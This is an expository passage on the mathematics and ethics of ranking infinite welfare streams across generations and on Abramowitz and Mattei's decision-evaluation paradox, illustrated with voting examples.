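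Another theorem in Zame's paper, that such rankings must leave almost all pairs of lists tied, is false. In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some of these rankings have almost no ties. They confirm that the theorems about proof and definition still hold.

In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He allowed each generation only two levels of welfare, 0 and 1, and proved that a complete and transitive ranking that treats generations equally and respects improvements exists only if a *non-Ramsey set* exists. Such a set divides the infinite sets of whole numbers into two classes so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both. Mathematicians cannot prove that one exists without some form of the axiom of choice.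 So a ranking that treats generations equally and respects improvements is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

The two authors make slightly different assumptions about which improvements must count.

| Result | Possible welfare levels | A list must be better if |
|---|---|---|
| Zame | every number from 0 to 1 | every generation gains |
| Zame | only 0 and 1 | at least one generation gains and none loses |
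| Lauwers | only 0 and 1 | infinitely many generations gain and none loses |

Lauwers also requires that a change in which no generation loses never makes a list worse. Zame points out that with only two welfare levels, it is easy to satisfy the condition in the first row by ranking the list of all 1s first and every other list equal. But that ranking treats a future with one unlucky generation as no better than one in which every generation is miserable.

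The German mathematician Hermann Weyl compared a proof that something exists, but that doesn't show how to find it, to news of a treasure without its location. Lauwers applies this comparison to these rankings and adds that nobody will ever find one.

The theorems cover every possible list, including lists that no finite text could specify. If a gain to even one generation counts as an improvement, no computable ranking exists even for only those lists that a program can generate. The reason is the same as with the endless list of residents, although neither paper includes the argument. For any program P, a list can assign generation n a welfare of 1 if P finishes at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. Comparing this list with a list of all 0s would reveal whether P finishes.

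### Incomplete rankings and discounting

If we accept an incomplete ranking, we can define one that treats generations equally. Under the *overtaking* criterion, one list is better than another if its running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead by some fixed amount. A policy that takes 0.5 from the first generation and gives 0.1 to each of the next ten is better than doing nothing, because the running total ends up 0.5 ahead. But the criterion cannot rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the lead keeps returning to zero.

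Comparing *long-run averages* also treats generations equally and leaves some pairs unranked. It has a more serious drawback: nothing that happens to finitely many generations can change a long-run average, so we could ruin the next thousand generations without making a list any worse.

*Discounting* gives a complete and explicit ranking by multiplying each generation's welfare by a weight that shrinks over time and adding the results. It respects improvements but does not treat generations equally. If each generation counts 10% less than the one before it, the fifty-first counts about 0.5% as much as the first. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

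Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes a criterion under which neither the present nor the future alone determines the ranking. This differs from requiring equal treatment, because a ranking by long-run averages treats generations equally but depends only on the distant future.

The problem disappears if the series of generations has a known end, because we can then add up everyone's welfare with equal weights. A planner could choose a date far beyond any likely end of humanity and count everyone equally until then. That seems better than steep discounting, but anyone born after the date would count for nothing.

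### Choosing by a condition and judging by it

In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a decision by the situation, the rule applied and the outcome. They use "axiom" for any condition that a decision may obey or violate. Their paradox is that someone can make every decision by following an axiom and still violate it each time, even if the axiom fixes one outcome in every case.

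Their proof uses an abstract case with two situations and two outcomes. For example, suppose a road crew has to obey this principle: "On dry nights, apply the rule 'always work'. On wet nights, apply the rule 'never work'." A program that follows the principle sends the crew out on dry nights and keeps it at home on wet ones. But the rule it applies is then "work only on dry nights", which is neither of the rules in the principle, so every decision violates the principle even though every outcome is correct.

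The paradox arises because a rule specifies outcomes for situations that have not occurred. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that the paradox cannot arise if an axiom fixes one outcome in each situation and depends only on the rule, or only on the situation and the outcome. The council's test depends only on the burdens and the chosen plan, so an inspector can apply it without knowing how the council chose the plan.

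They also give a more realistic example, a voting method called Black's rule. If some option beats every other in head-to-head votes, that option wins. Otherwise, the method uses the Borda count. Suppose a voter insists on the Borda count, and no option beats all the others. The organisers could tell the voter that they used the Borda count, but this would be misleading, because they would have used another method if one option had beaten all the others.

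Two axioms can allow the same outcomes in every situation and still differ in which decisions obey them. A program that learns only from situations and outcomes cannot tell such axioms apart, even if it sees every possible situation. Kant's test has the same difficulty, because two people can always act the same way on different maxims.

People who cannot see the rule are also easy to deceive. Abramowitz and Mattei consider three people who each insist on a different pair of Arrow's conditions (unanimity, independence and no dictator). For any set of rankings, someone can find an outcome that three different rules would each produce, and tell each person about a rule that meets both of their conditions.

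For example, suppose the organiser of the vote on the neighbours' plot announces the ranking playground, allotments, car park. The organiser tells someone who wants unanimity and independence that the ranking was copied from Mia's. The organiser tells a second person, who wants independence and no dictator, that the order is always the same, whatever people prefer. The organiser tells a third, who wants unanimity and no dictator, that it was a Borda count in which all three options scored 3 points and a tie-break favoured the playground, then the allotments. Each explanation fits the result, and all three may be false. If the organiser had to publish the rule before the neighbours voted, at most one of the three could hear the explanation they wanted.
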